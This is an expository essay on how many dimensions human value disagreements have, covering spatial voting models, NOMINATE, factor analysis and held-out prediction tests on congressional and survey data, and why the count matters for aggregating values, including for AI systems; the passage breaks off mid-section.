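# How many dimensions human value disagreements have, and why the number matters for aggregation

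## What a dimension of disagreement is and how it is counted

People disagree about taxes, abortion, immigration, assisted dying and thousands of other questions of value, and their positions on these questions tend to be correlated. For example, a member of the US Congress in the 1980s who wanted a higher minimum wage would probably also oppose the MX missile, although wages have no bearing on missiles (Poole and Rosenthal 1990, *Patterns of Congressional Voting*). Political scientists and psychologists explain such patterns with dimensions of disagreement, which are underlying axes on which people differ. A person's position on an axis helps predict their answers to many separate questions. The best-known axis runs from left to right. Researchers dispute how many others there are and how much of a person's opinions the axes explain.

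The number of dimensions matters to anyone who has to combine many people's values into one decision, such as a legislature or a company choosing the values that an AI system will follow. If two numbers per person were enough to predict everyone's answers to a thousand value questions, each person would have a place on a flat map, and combining their values would mean picking a spot that is not too far from too many people. If the answers to each question were unrelated to the others, combining them would take a thousand separate compromises. The number also affects whether voting can settle a disagreement, because with more than one dimension, majorities can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

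### Axes, considerations and descriptions

The number of axes is easily confused with the number of considerations within a single person's values. Somebody making up their mind about assisted dying may weigh pain, autonomy, religious duty, the family and the position of doctors, all for one question. In *The nature of belief systems in mass publics*, an early study of how voters' opinions are connected, Converse (1964) pointed out that a belief system can hold many elements and still concern something as narrow as the proper way to baptise.

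The other is the length of a complete description of human values. LessWrong's *Complexity of value*, a wiki entry on an online forum about rationality and AI, describes the thesis that human values have high Kolmogorov complexity, which means that even the shortest computer program that reproduced them would be long. Yudkowsky, who writes on AI alignment, concludes that an AI would not act acceptably if its goals fit into a small amount of code and it could not learn more by looking at humans.

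Neither number determines how many axes there are. A full description of the human body would fill a library, but a tailor needs only a handful of measurements because they only need to know how one customer differs from the next. Values may be similar. A conviction that everybody shares makes the description of human values longer without adding an axis. So human values could be enormously complicated even if people disagree along only two axes.

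### The spatial model

The spatial model is the standard way to make "axis" precise. It treats people and options as points in a space and assumes that people prefer nearer options. A person's own point, which political scientists call the ideal point, marks the policy that person would like best. A yes/no question adds two points, one for the outcome if yes wins and one for the outcome if no wins. In two dimensions, a straight line halfway between those two points, at right angles to the line joining them, separates the people who should vote yes from those who should vote no. Poole and Rosenthal call it the cutting line.

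Real people do not follow distance alone, so the model needs some room for chance. Clinton, Jackman and Rivers (2004), in *The Statistical Analysis of Roll Call Data*, let the appeal of an option fall with the square of its distance from the ideal point, add a normally distributed disturbance, and assume that the person picks whichever option then appeals more. Write γ for the ideal point, ζ for the yes option and ψ for the no option. Leaving chance aside, yes is ahead by

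|γ − ψ|² − |γ − ζ|²

Multiply out the squares and the term |γ|² turns up twice with opposite signs, so it cancels. What remains is 2(ζ − ψ)·γ + |ψ|² − |ζ|², which is a straight-line function of the ideal point. Dividing by σ, the size of the chance element, gives the formula in the notation of Marble and Tyler (2021), in *The Structure of Political Choices*:

P(yes) = Φ(α + β·γ)

Each person has an ideal point γ that stays the same across questions, and each question has its own α and β. α, which equals (|ψ|² − |ζ|²)/σ, sets how likely a person at the centre of the space is to answer yes. β, which equals 2(ζ − ψ)/σ, gives the direction in which the question divides people and how sharply it divides them. With two axes, β·γ is short for β₁γ₁ + β₂γ₂, and each further axis adds a term. Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability. For example, Φ(0) is 0.5,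 Φ(1) is about 0.84 and Φ(−1) is about 0.16.

For a question on a single axis with α = 0.5 and β = 1, a person at γ = 1 votes yes with probability Φ(1.5), or 93 percent. A person at γ = −1 votes yes with probability Φ(−0.5), or 31 percent. A person at γ = −0.5 is exactly at the cut, where the probability is Φ(0), or 50 percent.

Clinton and his co-authors note that educational testing has long used the same formula, with a pupil's ability in place of the ideal point and exam questions in place of votes. *ℓ0-Regularized Item Response Theory Model for Robust Ideal Point Estimation* (2025) still starts from the same squared distances, in any number of dimensions, to analyse recent votes in the US House of Representatives.

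### Six people and five questions

An invented example shows what the axes do. Six people answer five questions:

| | Raise the minimum wage | Public health insurance | Higher unemployment benefits | Legal cannabis | Assisted dying |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Ben | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Cleo | yes | yes | no | yes | no |
| Dev | no | yes | yes | no | no |
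| Eva | no | no | no | yes | yes |
| Finn | no | no | no | no | no |

We can place the six people on a line in the order of the table and give each question one cut, predicting yes for everyone above it and no for everyone below. The cut falls after Ben for unemployment benefits and assisted dying, after Cleo for the minimum wage and cannabis, and after Dev for health insurance. These predictions match 27 of the 30 answers, and no other ordering does better. The three exceptions are Dev's yes to unemployment benefits and Eva's yes to cannabis and to assisted dying.

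Both of Eva's misses occur because she is conservative about money and permissive about private life, a combination that a single line cannot represent. A second axis, for permissiveness, has Ada, Ben and Eva at the top, Cleo in the middle, and Dev and Finn at the bottom. Cuts across this axis get all twelve answers on cannabis and assisted dying right, but Dev's answer on unemployment benefits is still predicted wrongly. Perhaps Dev was once out of work. Marble and Tyler give almost exactly this case, of a fiscal conservative who favours generous benefits, as an example of an idiosyncratic opinion. Such an opinion can be sincere and stable, but it does not follow from Dev's place on any axis that the others share.

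### Scoring the fit

In the example one axis gets 90 percent of answers right and two get 97 percent. Those figures look better than they are, because anyone who guessed the majority answer to every question would already get 17 of the 30. Poole and Rosenthal therefore use the proportional reduction in error, or PRE:

PRE = 1 − (errors made by the model) / (number of people on the minority side)

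The denominator is the number of mistakes we would make by guessing the majority answer to every question. PRE is 0 if the axes remove none of those mistakes and 1 if they remove all of them. The minority answers to the five questions total 13. One axis leaves 3 mistakes, so its PRE is 1 − 3/13, or 0.77. Two axes leave 1 mistake, so their PRE is 1 − 1/13, or 0.92.

How much a second dimension appears to add depends on the measure. In *Scaling Roll Call Votes with wnominate in R*, Poole, Lewis and colleagues run their software on the US Senate of 1967–68. Moving from one dimension to two raises accuracy only from 80.5 to 84.3 percent, but it raises the PRE over all votes from 0.35 to 0.48. High accuracy for one axis does not by itself show that there is only one, because a single axis will partly predict any division that is not at right angles to it. Poole and Rosenthal calculated that if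 legislators were scattered evenly over a disc and voted without error on two equally important axes, a single axis would still classify 78.9 percent of their votes correctly.

### Finding axes nobody has labelled

The example was easier than most real cases because its questions had obvious themes. Researchers usually have only the answers and must work out the axes from them. Factor analysis is the oldest general method for doing this. It starts from the correlations between every pair of questions and looks for a few unobserved variables, called factors, that would produce them. In the example, answers on the minimum wage and health insurance correlate at 0.71, while answers on health insurance and assisted dying are uncorrelated. The method writes each answer as a weighted sum of the person's factor scores plus a remainder specific to that question. The weights, called loadings, play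 the same role as β in the voting formula. Clinton and his co-authors remark that factor analysis does not follow neatly from any theory of how legislators choose, but it takes little computation, and the spatial programs use it as a starting point.

Factor analysis returns as many factors as the analyst asks for, so the analyst has to decide how many to keep. Analysts often plot how much variation each successive factor explains and look for the point where the curve flattens. In the Senate data just mentioned, the variation explained drops steeply after the second factor. A related measure, the effective rank, summarizes the whole table of correlations as a single number, which is lower when fewer directions account for most of the variation. *SimPol* (2026) uses it to compare the structure of opinion in two groups of European countries.

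Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2026) explain in *An efficient adaptive dimension selection algorithm for multidimensional probit graded response models* that using too few dimensions misses real structure and biases the estimates, while using too many fits noise. They tested their procedure on simulated questionnaires with a known number of dimensions. When there were two, it always found two. When there were four, it found all four in just 16 percent of runs with 200 respondents and 40 questions, because the procedure favors fewer dimensions and there was too little data to outweigh that. With 1,000 respondents and 100 questions, it found four in 96 percent of runs. A low count from a small survey may therefore reflect the survey's size more than the true number of dimensions.

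### The held-out test

The opposite danger is counting too many dimensions. In the example, an analyst with two axes can fit even Dev's stray answer by moving people along the permissiveness axis and tilting the cuts. The fit is then perfect but means little, because the model has almost as many adjustable numbers as there are answers. By the formula of Clinton and his co-authors, a model with n people, m questions and d dimensions has nd + m(d + 1) unknowns. With six people, five questions and two dimensions, that is 27 unknowns for 30 answers.

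The remedy is to test a model on answers that were not used to fit it. Marble and Tyler hide a random tenth of the individual answers, fit the model to the rest, and check how well it predicts the hidden ones. They don't hide all of a person's answers or all the answers to a question, because the model could not then estimate that person's or question's position. They repeat the test with one dimension, two dimensions and so on, and with a model that has no ideal points and predicts the same answer for everyone. Adding a real dimension improves the predictions, whereas adding a spurious one doesn't change them or makes them worse.

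Such a strict test does not always favour a low count. Marble and Tyler point out that when other researchers applied similar models to film ratings on Netflix, overfitting became a problem only after 30 or 60 dimensions.

Counting axes by their share of the variation, without testing them on hidden ratings, can give the wrong number. *Two Fault Lines* (Andreou and Sirivianos, 2026) shows this with Community Notes, the fact-checking system on X in which users rate each other's notes. The study fitted models with zero to three axes to about 56 million ratings, hiding 2 percent of them. On a scale from 0 to 1, the typical error on the hidden ratings was 0.377 with no axes, 0.309 with one, 0.290 with two and 0.289 with three, so the second axis helped and the third barely did. Yet in the three-axis model the axes took 36, 33 and 31 percent of the variation, which anyone going by shares would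 read as three axes of nearly equal weight. When the study fitted two axes to randomly shuffled ratings, in which no axis could exist, each took half the variation even though they predicted nothing.

In a harder version of the test, they learned each rater's position from eight topics and used it to predict ratings of notes on two other topics, COVID and Ukraine. Adding the second axis cut the typical error from 0.335 to 0.271 on COVID notes and from 0.352 to 0.282 on Ukraine notes. A dimension is supposed to be a position that carries over from some questions to quite different ones, and this test comes closest to checking for that.

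No neutral procedure determines the number of dimensions. *Issue-Specific Polarization and Cohesion in a Multi-Party Legislature* (2026) compares models with one to six dimensions on the same votes, using three standard criteria that trade fit against complexity differently. One criterion gets worse with every added dimension and so favours a single axis. The other two keep improving up to six dimensions, although by far the largest gain comes with the second. A person's estimated position also depends on the data used. *Estimating Consensus Ideal Points Using Multi-Source Data* (2026) notes that estimates from a politician's votes can differ greatly from estimates based on campaign platforms. Any claim about the number of dimensions therefore needs to specify the data and criterion behind it.

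### Dimensionality and constraint

How many axes people share is a different question from how far those axes determine what people think. Converse introduced the term "constraint" for the latter, meaning how well one can predict a person's other opinions from one already known. For example, one would expect someone who opposes expanding Social Security to also oppose federal aid for education. Marble and Tyler argue that later writers confused the two ideas by treating weak constraint as a sign of many dimensions. They define dimensionality as the number of shared axes the model needs, and constraint as how much better one predicts a person's answers after learning their position on those axes.

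The voting formula shows the difference. In the earlier case, with α = 0.5 and β = 1, someone who did not know a person's position would have to give everyone the same chance of voting yes, about 64 percent if ideal points follow a standard normal distribution. Learning the two people's positions changes that to 93 percent for one and 31 percent for the other. If β is 0.1 instead, there is still exactly one axis and the two people have the same positions, but knowing those positions barely improves the prediction. Their chances of voting yes are 73 and 66 percent, compared with 69 percent for a person of unknown position.

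All four combinations are possible. Imagine four towns that each vote on a hundred questions:

- In Alder a single quarrel over growth governs everything, and one number per resident predicts 95 answers in a hundred. Dimensionality is low and constraint is high.
- Birch has the same single quarrel, but most answers depend on whose street floods and whose child has asthma. One number lifts the correct guesses from 60 to 66, and a second number adds nothing. Both dimensionality and constraint are low.
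- Cedar quarrels over growth, religion, language and drink, and a resident's side in one quarrel gives no clue to the others. It takes four numbers per resident to predict 95 answers. Both are high.
- Elm has Cedar's four quarrels, but each only nudges people, and all four numbers together get from 60 to 66. Dimensionality is high and constraint is low.

Answers are only weakly correlated in both Birch and Elm, so a researcher who looked only at the strength of the correlations could easily conclude that Birch has many dimensions when it has one. To tell the towns apart, the researcher has to add axes and test whether they improve predictions of hidden answers. Neither the strength of the correlations nor the number of dimensions measures how much an axis matters. An axis that predicts few answers may still predict answers to the questions people are prepared to fight over.

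### The same map with different axes

Knowing how many axes there are does not tell us what each one represents. In the voting formula, rotating people and questions together about the centre of the space leaves every distance, and therefore every predicted vote, unchanged. Clinton and his co-authors point out that no data can distinguish between the rotated versions. Similarly, directions on a street map can use north and east or uptown and crosstown, and either way two numbers locate every address.

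Poole and Rosenthal regard two readings of the axes in their map of Congress as informative. After the Second World War, votes on the minimum wage mostly divided members from left to right, and the Senate's vote on the Civil Rights Act of 1964 divided them almost purely from top to bottom, South against North. These votes suggest an economic axis and a regional or social one. But most of the votes that the magazine *Congressional Quarterly* picked out as important divided members diagonally. If the axes are turned by 45 degrees, one separates liberals from conservatives within each party, and the other measures party loyalty.

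It is often much safer to say that there are two dimensions than to say that they are economics and culture, because researchers usually fix the axes by convention. For instance, they may choose the direction in which the data spread out most as the first axis. When the spread is nearly the same in all directions, the data barely determine which direction that is. Andreou and Sirivianos, who encountered this problem, interpret the second axis in their main model as trust in institutions, but the second axis in their test on unseen topics correlated equally weakly with both axes of the main model. They conclude that a second dimension carries over between topics, but do not claim that it is trust in institutions.

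There are three competing views of how many dimensions value disagreements have. The first is that one or two dimensions capture most disagreement, and its main support is Poole and Rosenthal's work on Congress. The second is that most disagreement is specific to the issue and the person. The central evidence for it is Marble and Tyler's finding that a shared axis only weakly predicts ordinary Americans' answers. The third is that the count is low because parties, agendas and questionnaires determine which disagreements are voted on or asked about.

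## The view that one or two dimensions capture most disagreement

The best evidence for a low count comes from the US Congress, which has kept a public record of its members' votes since 1789. Poole and Rosenthal took every recorded vote, or roll call, from then until 1985. They excluded near-unanimous votes, in which the minority was under 2.5 percent, and members who cast fewer than 25 votes in a two-year Congress. This left 10,428,617 individual yes-or-no choices, made by 9,759 representatives and 1,714 senators across 70,234 roll calls.

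A two-dimensional map of this data needs two numbers for each member and four for each roll call (two for the yes outcome and two for the no outcome), or 303,882 in total. The data include about 34 yes-or-no choices per number, so the model has far less room to fit noise than a model of six people and five questions.

### How NOMINATE finds positions

Poole and Rosenthal's program, NOMINATE (for "nominal three-step estimation"), places members and roll calls on the same map. The best position for each depends on the positions of the others, so the program starts with rough estimates and then improves one set of positions at a time.

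The rough guess comes from how often members agree. For every pair who served together, the program takes the percentage of votes on which they were on the same side, subtracts it from 100, divides by 50 and squares the result. A pair who always agree get a squared distance of 0, and a pair who never agree get 4. Standard scaling methods turn the table of distances into starting coordinates. The program then goes through these steps:

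1. It holds the members still and finds, for each roll call, the yes and no points that make the actual votes most probable.
2. It holds the roll calls still and moves each member to the position that makes that member's own votes most probable.
3. It does the same for each further axis, and then re-estimates how closely members in general follow distance.
4. It begins again, and stops once the positions correlate above 0.99 with those of the previous round.

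"Most probable" depends on a formula for choice, and NOMINATE's differs a little from the one with Φ. An outcome at distance d from a member has the appeal

u = b · exp(−d²/8)

and the chance of a yes vote is exp(u_yes) / (exp(u_yes) + exp(u_no)). The constant b measures how strongly distance governs votes compared with everything else. At 15.75, a typical estimate for Congress, a member 0.2 from the yes outcome and 0.8 from the no outcome votes yes about 76 percent of the time. (The whole map is about 2 units wide.) The formula makes appeal fall off in a bell shape, so that differences between remote options count for little. Poole and Rosenthal's example is the liberal senator Ted Kennedy, who might see little to choose between a proposal to the taste of John Warner, a Republican, and one to the taste of the far more conservative Jesse Helms. Helms might see a very large difference.

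The method can't precisely place legislators at the extremes. Someone who always votes on the liberal side could be anywhere on the far left, so the program has to cap how far out it places such people. It did this for 4.2 percent of House members in the two-dimensional model.

To check whether the program would find a left-right line in any data, Poole and Rosenthal ran the one-dimensional version on coin tosses. The fitted model gave these random votes a typical probability of 0.507, hardly better than chance. For real senators with one fixed position each, the same measure was 0.660.

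### What a second and third axis add

With one axis and a fixed position for each senator, the model classifies 80.0 percent of individual votes correctly. A second axis raises this to 83.6 percent and a third to 84.1. If senators' positions can drift steadily over their careers, the figures are 81.3, 84.5 and 85.5 percent, but the third axis adds 77,479 parameters for a gain of one percentage point. On votes where the minority was at least 40 percent, the fixed-position model still classifies 78.9 percent correctly with one axis and 82.7 percent with two, so lopsided votes don't explain the good fit.

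Always guessing the majority side would get about 66 percent of all votes right. Compared with that baseline, one axis removes about two fifths of the errors, and two axes remove about half. That is a strong result for so simple a model, but it leaves many votes unexplained. Poole and Rosenthal attribute these to constituencies' particular interests, vote trading and other strategic behaviour.

The small gain from the second axis might also be misleading. As Kenneth Koford objected in 1989, one axis can do well even in a world with several. The 78.9 percent that a single axis would get right in an error-free world with two equal axes is suspiciously close to the real figure. Poole and Rosenthal reply that this is the wrong comparison, because real members do not vote without error. Two axes classify only about 83.5 percent of real votes. If the two were equally important and fitted that well,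 a single axis would get

0.835 × 0.789 + 0.165 × 0.211 = 0.694

or 69.4 percent. (The last term covers votes where the member's error and the axis's error cancel out.) The actual figure of about 80 is far above that.

They also tried each axis on its own. In the House, the main axis correctly classified 84.3 percent of votes and the second 70.8 percent, compared with 66.7 percent for always guessing the majority side. The main axis did better in all 99 Houses. This seems to me the better of the two replies, because the calculation above assumes that members are spread evenly over a disc, when in fact they cluster by party. Aldrich and Sparks (2014, *Polarization and Ideology*) found in simulations that such clustering can itself make voting look low-dimensional.

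Poole and Rosenthal tested whether there were many weaker dimensions beyond the main one by fitting up to 50 dimensions to three Houses with very different politics. In the House of 1981–82, one dimension correctly classified 84.1 percent of votes, a second added very little, and the rest looked like noise. The House of 1957–58 clearly had two dimensions and showed little sign of more. The House of 1851–52, during the crisis over slavery, showed evidence of up to four, but even four correctly classified only 78 percent of its votes. Poole and Rosenthal concluded that voting either fits a spatial model with few dimensions or hardly fits one at all.

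Another of their tests comes closer to the ordinary meaning of "dimension". If welfare, foreign policy and the management of the economy were separate dimensions, members should line up differently on each. Poole and Rosenthal split the 1,540 roll calls of the 95th House (1977–78) into four groups by subject, scaled each group separately on one axis, and compared the distances between members across the groups. The distances correlated at about 0.9 between government management, social welfare and a mixed group of other domestic topics. Foreign and defence policy had lower correlations with the other groups, between 0.72 and 0.80. Members' positions on foreign policy were therefore partly independent of their positions on domestic topics, but much less than a separate dimension would require.

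The positions also help predict later votes. Using only votes from 1985 and the announced positions of two senators near the middle, the model predicted that the Senate would reject Robert Bork's 1987 nomination to the Supreme Court by 59 to 41. The Senate rejected him by 58 to 42, and the model was right about 93 of the 100 senators.

### When Congress needed a second axis

The number of dimensions needed to describe voting in Congress has changed over time, and race explains most of the changes. From the late 1830s to 1846, two dimensions described votes on slavery well, but one did not. Between 1847 and 1852, even two dimensions no longer described them well. The Whig party then collapsed and the Republicans replaced it. From 1853, slavery votes lined up almost perfectly along the main dimension, because slavery had become the main issue dividing the parties.

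Civil rights votes, by contrast, needed a second axis. After the subject returned to the House in 1941, adding that axis always raised the proportional reduction in error on these votes by at least 0.10 for thirty years, and in five Houses by more than 0.5. In some of those years the main axis predicted almost nothing about them. Southern Democrats had voted much like other Democrats in the early 1930s, but they moved away from the rest of the party until Congress effectively had three parties. As more Black southerners gained the vote, southern Democrats moved back towards their party, and by the 1980s one axis was again nearly enough to predict votes.

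### Congress since 1985

The website Voteview has kept the scaling up to date using DW-NOMINATE, a later version of the program. According to Voteview's *About the project*, the main axis still runs from liberal to conservative, and the second captures splits within the parties in particular periods, over slavery, currency, nativism, civil rights and lifestyle issues. Lewis (2026), in *Polarization in Congress*, measures the gap between the parties as the distance between their average positions on the main axis, and counts as moderate anyone within 0.25 of its centre. In the House of 1879, 13 percent of members were moderates by this definition, and the parties were 0.79 apart.

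Party now predicts votes unusually well. Roll Call's *Vote studies* (2026) ranks 2025 as the most partisan year for floor votes in the study's history. A single axis should therefore predict votes very well, but it becomes harder to tell whether that axis represents ideology or just party membership.

A single axis can also classify nearly all votes and still put some people in the wrong place. The University of Chicago's *Roll-call votes may understate polarization in Congress, study finds* describes a study by Anthony Fowler and Jeffrey Lewis of House votes from 1889 to 2022. Protest votes, in which members of the majority party vote against bills they would otherwise support, make up only about 1 to 3 percent of votes. But they cause the usual models to rank Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez and other members of the left-wing "Squad" between the 56th and the 187th most liberal members of the House.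 When the model allows for protest votes, they are six of the seven most liberal.

The same votes could be evidence for a second dimension, perhaps one separating party loyalists from rebels. *ℓ0-Regularized Item Response Theory Model for Robust Ideal Point Estimation* fits both one-dimensional and two-dimensional models to the Houses of 2019–20 and 2021–22, and identifies protest voters consistently with either. It recommends the one-dimensional model for studying protest as a strategy and the two-dimensional model for asking whether protest reflects a separate preference. The votes alone may not show whether protest is a strategy or a separate preference, since a left-wing member who votes no because a bill does too little leaves the same record as one who votes no out of dislike for the leadership.

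### Other assemblies

Two-party politics might fully explain why Congress looks so simple. The European Parliament is a useful comparison because its members belong to national parties, sit in European party groups and represent countries with different histories and economies. In *Dimensions of Politics in the European Parliament*, Hix, Noury and Roland (2005) expected that voting there might have many dimensions. They applied NOMINATE to every roll call from 1979 to 2001, a dataset of over 12,000 roll calls and more than 2,000 members.

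Noury, Hix and Roland found one main axis and a weaker second one in European Parliament votes. To interpret the axes, they compared members' positions with independent measures of where each national party stood. The main axis was the left-right divide of domestic politics. The second reflected attitudes to European integration, and also whether a member's party was in "government" at the European level, through the Council and the Commission. A different scaling method gave very similar positions. *Dimensions of politics in the European Parliament* (2006), the published version of the study, keeps both readings of the second axis.

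One limitation is that the Parliament takes only about a third of its votes by roll call, and party groups can choose which ones. *Ideology in times of crisis*, which covers votes from 2004 to 2019, finds that support for the European Union overtook left and right as the main divide in 2014. The number of important axes stayed small while their content changed, much as happened in Congress over slavery.

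Researchers who study votes in the United Nations General Assembly have usually wanted to measure each country's foreign policy more than to count dimensions. Bailey, Strezhnev and Voeten (2017) place countries on a single axis, which they interpret as each country's attitude to the US-led international order. This makes the votes easy to compare across decades. But they chose one dimension in advance, so their scores are weak evidence that a second would add little.

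Evidence from the US Supreme Court supports the low count more directly. In *Dimensionality on the Supreme Court*, Bailey estimated a second dimension from the data alone and found it hard to interpret and unstable over time. He had more success when he started with a specific idea, such as respect for precedent, and tested whether it led justices to depart from their left-right positions. This approach helped explain some important outcomes, though less so in recent years.

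South Korea is a counterexample to the claim that one dimension is enough. *Issue-Specific Polarization and Cohesion in a Multi-Party Legislature* reports that one-dimensional models give unstable or contradictory positions for members of its National Assembly, and attributes this to conflicts along several lines at once. This does not refute the broader view that one or two dimensions suffice, but researchers cannot assume that the American pattern holds elsewhere.

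### Why there might be so few

There are thousands of political issues and no law that ties opinions on them together. The usual explanation for a low count is a theory about two spaces. The large one, which theorists call the action space, has a dimension for every issue and government policy. The small one, the basic space, has only the few axes on which people differ in general outlook. A person's position on issue k then follows from their place γ in the basic space:

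position on issue k = c_k + w_k · γ

The constant c_k is the position of someone at the centre, and w_k measures how strongly, and in which direction, positions on the issue depend on each axis. Swatton's *Low-Dimensional Ideology is a Special Case of the Manifold Hypothesis* compares this model with the machine-learning idea that data with many variables often lie on or near a much simpler surface.

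The equation describes the pattern but doesn't explain why positions on different issues go together. Swatton takes three possible explanations from Converse. Sometimes the link is logical, because one belief gives a reason for another. Sometimes people are attached to a system of thought, such as Marxism, that brings a set of beliefs with it. Often people just share a sense of which beliefs belong together, and that sense varies between countries and periods.

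Limited attention makes that last source more powerful. Nobody can study every issue in an election. The political scientists Melvin Hinich and Michael Munger argued that ideological labels help, because a voter who knows roughly where a party stands can infer its position on issues the voter has never studied. Swatton goes further and suggests that a typical voter may have a left-right outlook but no meaningful separate view on, say, redistribution. On this account, a voter who is asked about redistribution in a survey works out an answer from that outlook.

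Politicians have their own reasons to keep the package together. Poole and Rosenthal point out that cautious voters value a predictable representative, and that a reputation helps to attract campaign money. Hix and colleagues describe how a few members of each party group in the European Parliament specialise in a subject and work out the group's position, which the leaders pass on to everyone else. A member who has no time to read a bill on fisheries can follow the group, and the vote on fisheries then divides members along the same line as the vote on working hours.

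All of these mechanisms predict some bundling, but not exactly one or two axes. Several would produce few axes even among people whose considered values had little in common.

### A harder test for the public

The view that one or two dimensions capture most disagreement is much bolder when applied to ordinary people than to legislators, who are professionals and answer to parties. Hare, Highton and Jones (2024) gave the claim about ordinary people what they call a hard test, using multidimensional scaling, which Swatton recommends for checking whether opinions have a simple structure.

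Most methods start from the questions and ask which answers go together. This one starts from the people and asks how much each pair disagrees. Take four of the six people in the invented example, who answered five questions each. These are the numbers of questions on which they disagree:

| | Ada | Dev | Eva | Finn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 0 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Dev | 3 | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| Eva | 3 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
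| Finn | 5 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

Ada and Finn disagree on all five questions, so they belong at opposite ends of a line. Dev and Eva each disagree with Ada on three questions and with Finn on two, so they share a spot slightly nearer to Finn. But Dev and Eva disagree with each other on four questions. A two-dimensional map can separate them by placing Dev above the line and Eva below it.

The nonmetric form of the method only tries to get the order right, so that pairs who disagree more end up further apart. It measures failure by a quantity called stress,

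stress = √( Σ(d − d̂)² / Σd² )

where d is the distance between two people on the map, d̂ is the nearest value to it that would respect the order of the disagreements, and the sums run over all pairs. With 1,000 respondents there are 499,500 pairs to satisfy. The researcher draws the best map in one dimension, then in two, and sees how much the stress falls.

The test is harder because methods that look for the greatest variation among the questions can produce one dimension too easily. As Swatton explains, they may place unusual but coherent people, such as libertarians or left-wing authoritarians, in the middle of the line, where they look like moderates, as happened to Dev and Eva. By contrast, multidimensional scaling counts it as an error when two people who disagree a lot end up close together.

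Swatton considers the existing tests of low-dimensional ideology indirect but good. He also notes that the opinions of people who know more about politics are usually more strongly correlated, and in predictable ways. A population could therefore share one axis while only its better-informed members follow it closely. Marble and Tyler tested how well hidden answers could be predicted, and likewise found that one dimension describes American opinion best.

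### Heckman and Snyder's higher count

The main statistical challenge to this view is Heckman and Snyder's *Linear Probability Models of the Demand for Attributes* (1996), which analysed congressional votes with a different model and found more dimensions than Poole and Rosenthal had. They concluded that attributes specific to particular issues, as well as ideology, matter a great deal in how members vote. By their count, there are too many dimensions for the median voter model, in which the member in the middle of a single line decides the outcome. Other researchers usually report Heckman and Snyder's count as five or more.

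They also start from ideal points and squared distances. The difference lies in the element of chance. Where other models use a bell-shaped disturbance, they use one that is equally likely to take any value within a range. The probability of a yes vote is then a straight line,

P(yes) = α + β·γ

without the Φ that bends it into an S. This is a great convenience, because ordinary factor analysis can estimate a straight-line model quickly, and the researcher can count how many factors are statistically significant.

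But a straight line can run below 0 or above 1, which no probability can do. With α = 0.5 and β = 0.4, a member at γ = 2 would vote yes with a probability of 1.3. And when votes follow position closely, the straight line can turn one dimension into several. Suppose four members stand on a line and vote without error on three bills, with the cut after the first member, then after the second, then after the third:

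| | Bill 1 | Bill 2 | Bill 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| Member 2 | no | yes | yes |
| Member 3 | no | no | yes |
| Member 4 | no | no | no |

One position per member and one cut per bill reproduce every vote. A straight-line model needs three factors to do the same, and they account for 68, 20 and 12 percent of the variation. The extra two factors come from the shape of the curve, not from what the members care about. How far this explains Heckman and Snyder's result depends on how much chance affects real votes. If chance plays a large part, the S-shaped curve is nearly straight over the range that matters, and extra factors are more likely to reflect real differences in what members care about.

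The two sides also use different standards for what counts as a dimension. With ten million votes, even a tiny regularity will be statistically significant. Poole and Rosenthal say they therefore care more about whether a result is substantively important, and an axis that adds half a percentage point does not impress them. Someone who wants to know whether a fifth influence on voting exists may still want to count such an axis.

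Leibon, Pauls and colleagues (2011), in *Partition Decomposition for Roll Call Data*, show that Heckman and Snyder's model gives nearly the same map as Poole and Rosenthal's if one fixes the number of factors in advance and uses the factors as coordinates. They then try a third approach. They sort members into clusters with similar records, subtract what the cluster averages explain, and look for new clusters in the remainder, until only noise is left. In the Senate of 2003–04, the first round gave essentially one dimension, based on party. The second round divided senators differently, over particular issues. They conclude that both sides are partly right, because one or two factors dominate but weaker ones add further dimensions. Their model also predicts votes better than either of the other two, though it has more freedom to fit them.

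The choice of formula also affects how many groups a model finds. *Euclidean Ideal Point Estimation From Roll-Call Data via Distance-Based Bipartite Network Models* (2025) simulates a legislature of two parties with three factions each. A standard model based on β·γ merges the six factions into about three groups, while a model based on the plain distance between members and bills separates all six. So a map with few dimensions can contain more divisions than its number of axes suggests, and the standard methods may miss them.

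Everson, Valelly and Wiseman, in *NOMINATE and American Political History*, consider the debate more or less over because NOMINATE's scores correlate closely with those of rival methods. This is a good reason to trust the scores but a weaker reason to trust the number of dimensions, since two methods can place the same people on the left and still differ in whether they find other dimensions that matter.

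Poole and Rosenthal's results include a case that supports Heckman and Snyder. Votes on agriculture fitted the main axis well just after the Second World War, needed the second axis by the 1950s, and by the 1970s largely fitted neither. In the House of 1977–78, one axis removed only 21 percent of the errors made by guessing that every member votes with the majority, and two axes removed 37 percent. Poole and Rosenthal suspect that the same is true of any issue that moves money to particular places. A member from a wheat-growing district may vote for wheat subsidies whatever their ideology.

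## The view that most disagreement is specific to issues and persons

Ideology predicts most of what members of Congress do, but it predicts their farm votes less well. Many researchers believe that ordinary citizens' opinions on most issues resemble those farm votes. On this view, a person's opinion on wheat subsidies or abortion comes mostly from that person's own reasons about that issue, and little from a general outlook shared with others.

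Converse made the classic case for this view in 1964. He defined a belief system as a set of ideas and attitudes that constrain one another. To see how far Americans had such systems, he compared candidates for Congress in the 1958 elections with the electorate, and found that the candidates' opinions were much more closely connected. He concluded that few voters organised their views along one liberal-conservative line. He did see other connections. For instance, sympathy or hostility towards Black Americans could shape a voter's opinions on several policies and have no bearing on the rest.

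Opinions may fail to correlate because people have no real opinion and answer more or less at random, as Converse suspected many did. In that case there is little to aggregate. But people may also have firm opinions that don't follow from one another, which leaves a great deal to aggregate.

### Asking the same people twice

One interview can't separate these cases, but two can. Lauderdale, Hanretty and Vivyan (2018), in *Decomposing Public Opinion Variation into Ideology, Idiosyncrasy, and Instability*, used a survey by the political scientist David Broockman, who put 13 policy questions to Americans in January 2014 and again in late February. The first round had 1,137 respondents, of whom 513 also took part in the second. Lauderdale and his co-authors treat each answer as the sum of three parts:

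answer = β·γ + ν + ε

As in the voting formula, γ is the person's position on a shared axis and β is how strongly the question depends on that position. Together they represent ideology. The new term ν represents idiosyncratic opinion, the person's own deviation on that question, which is the same in both interviews. The last term, ε, represents instability and changes from one interview to the next.

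In the invented example, Dev unexpectedly favoured higher unemployment benefits. His answer is idiosyncratic if he gives it again six weeks later, and unstable if he has switched by then.

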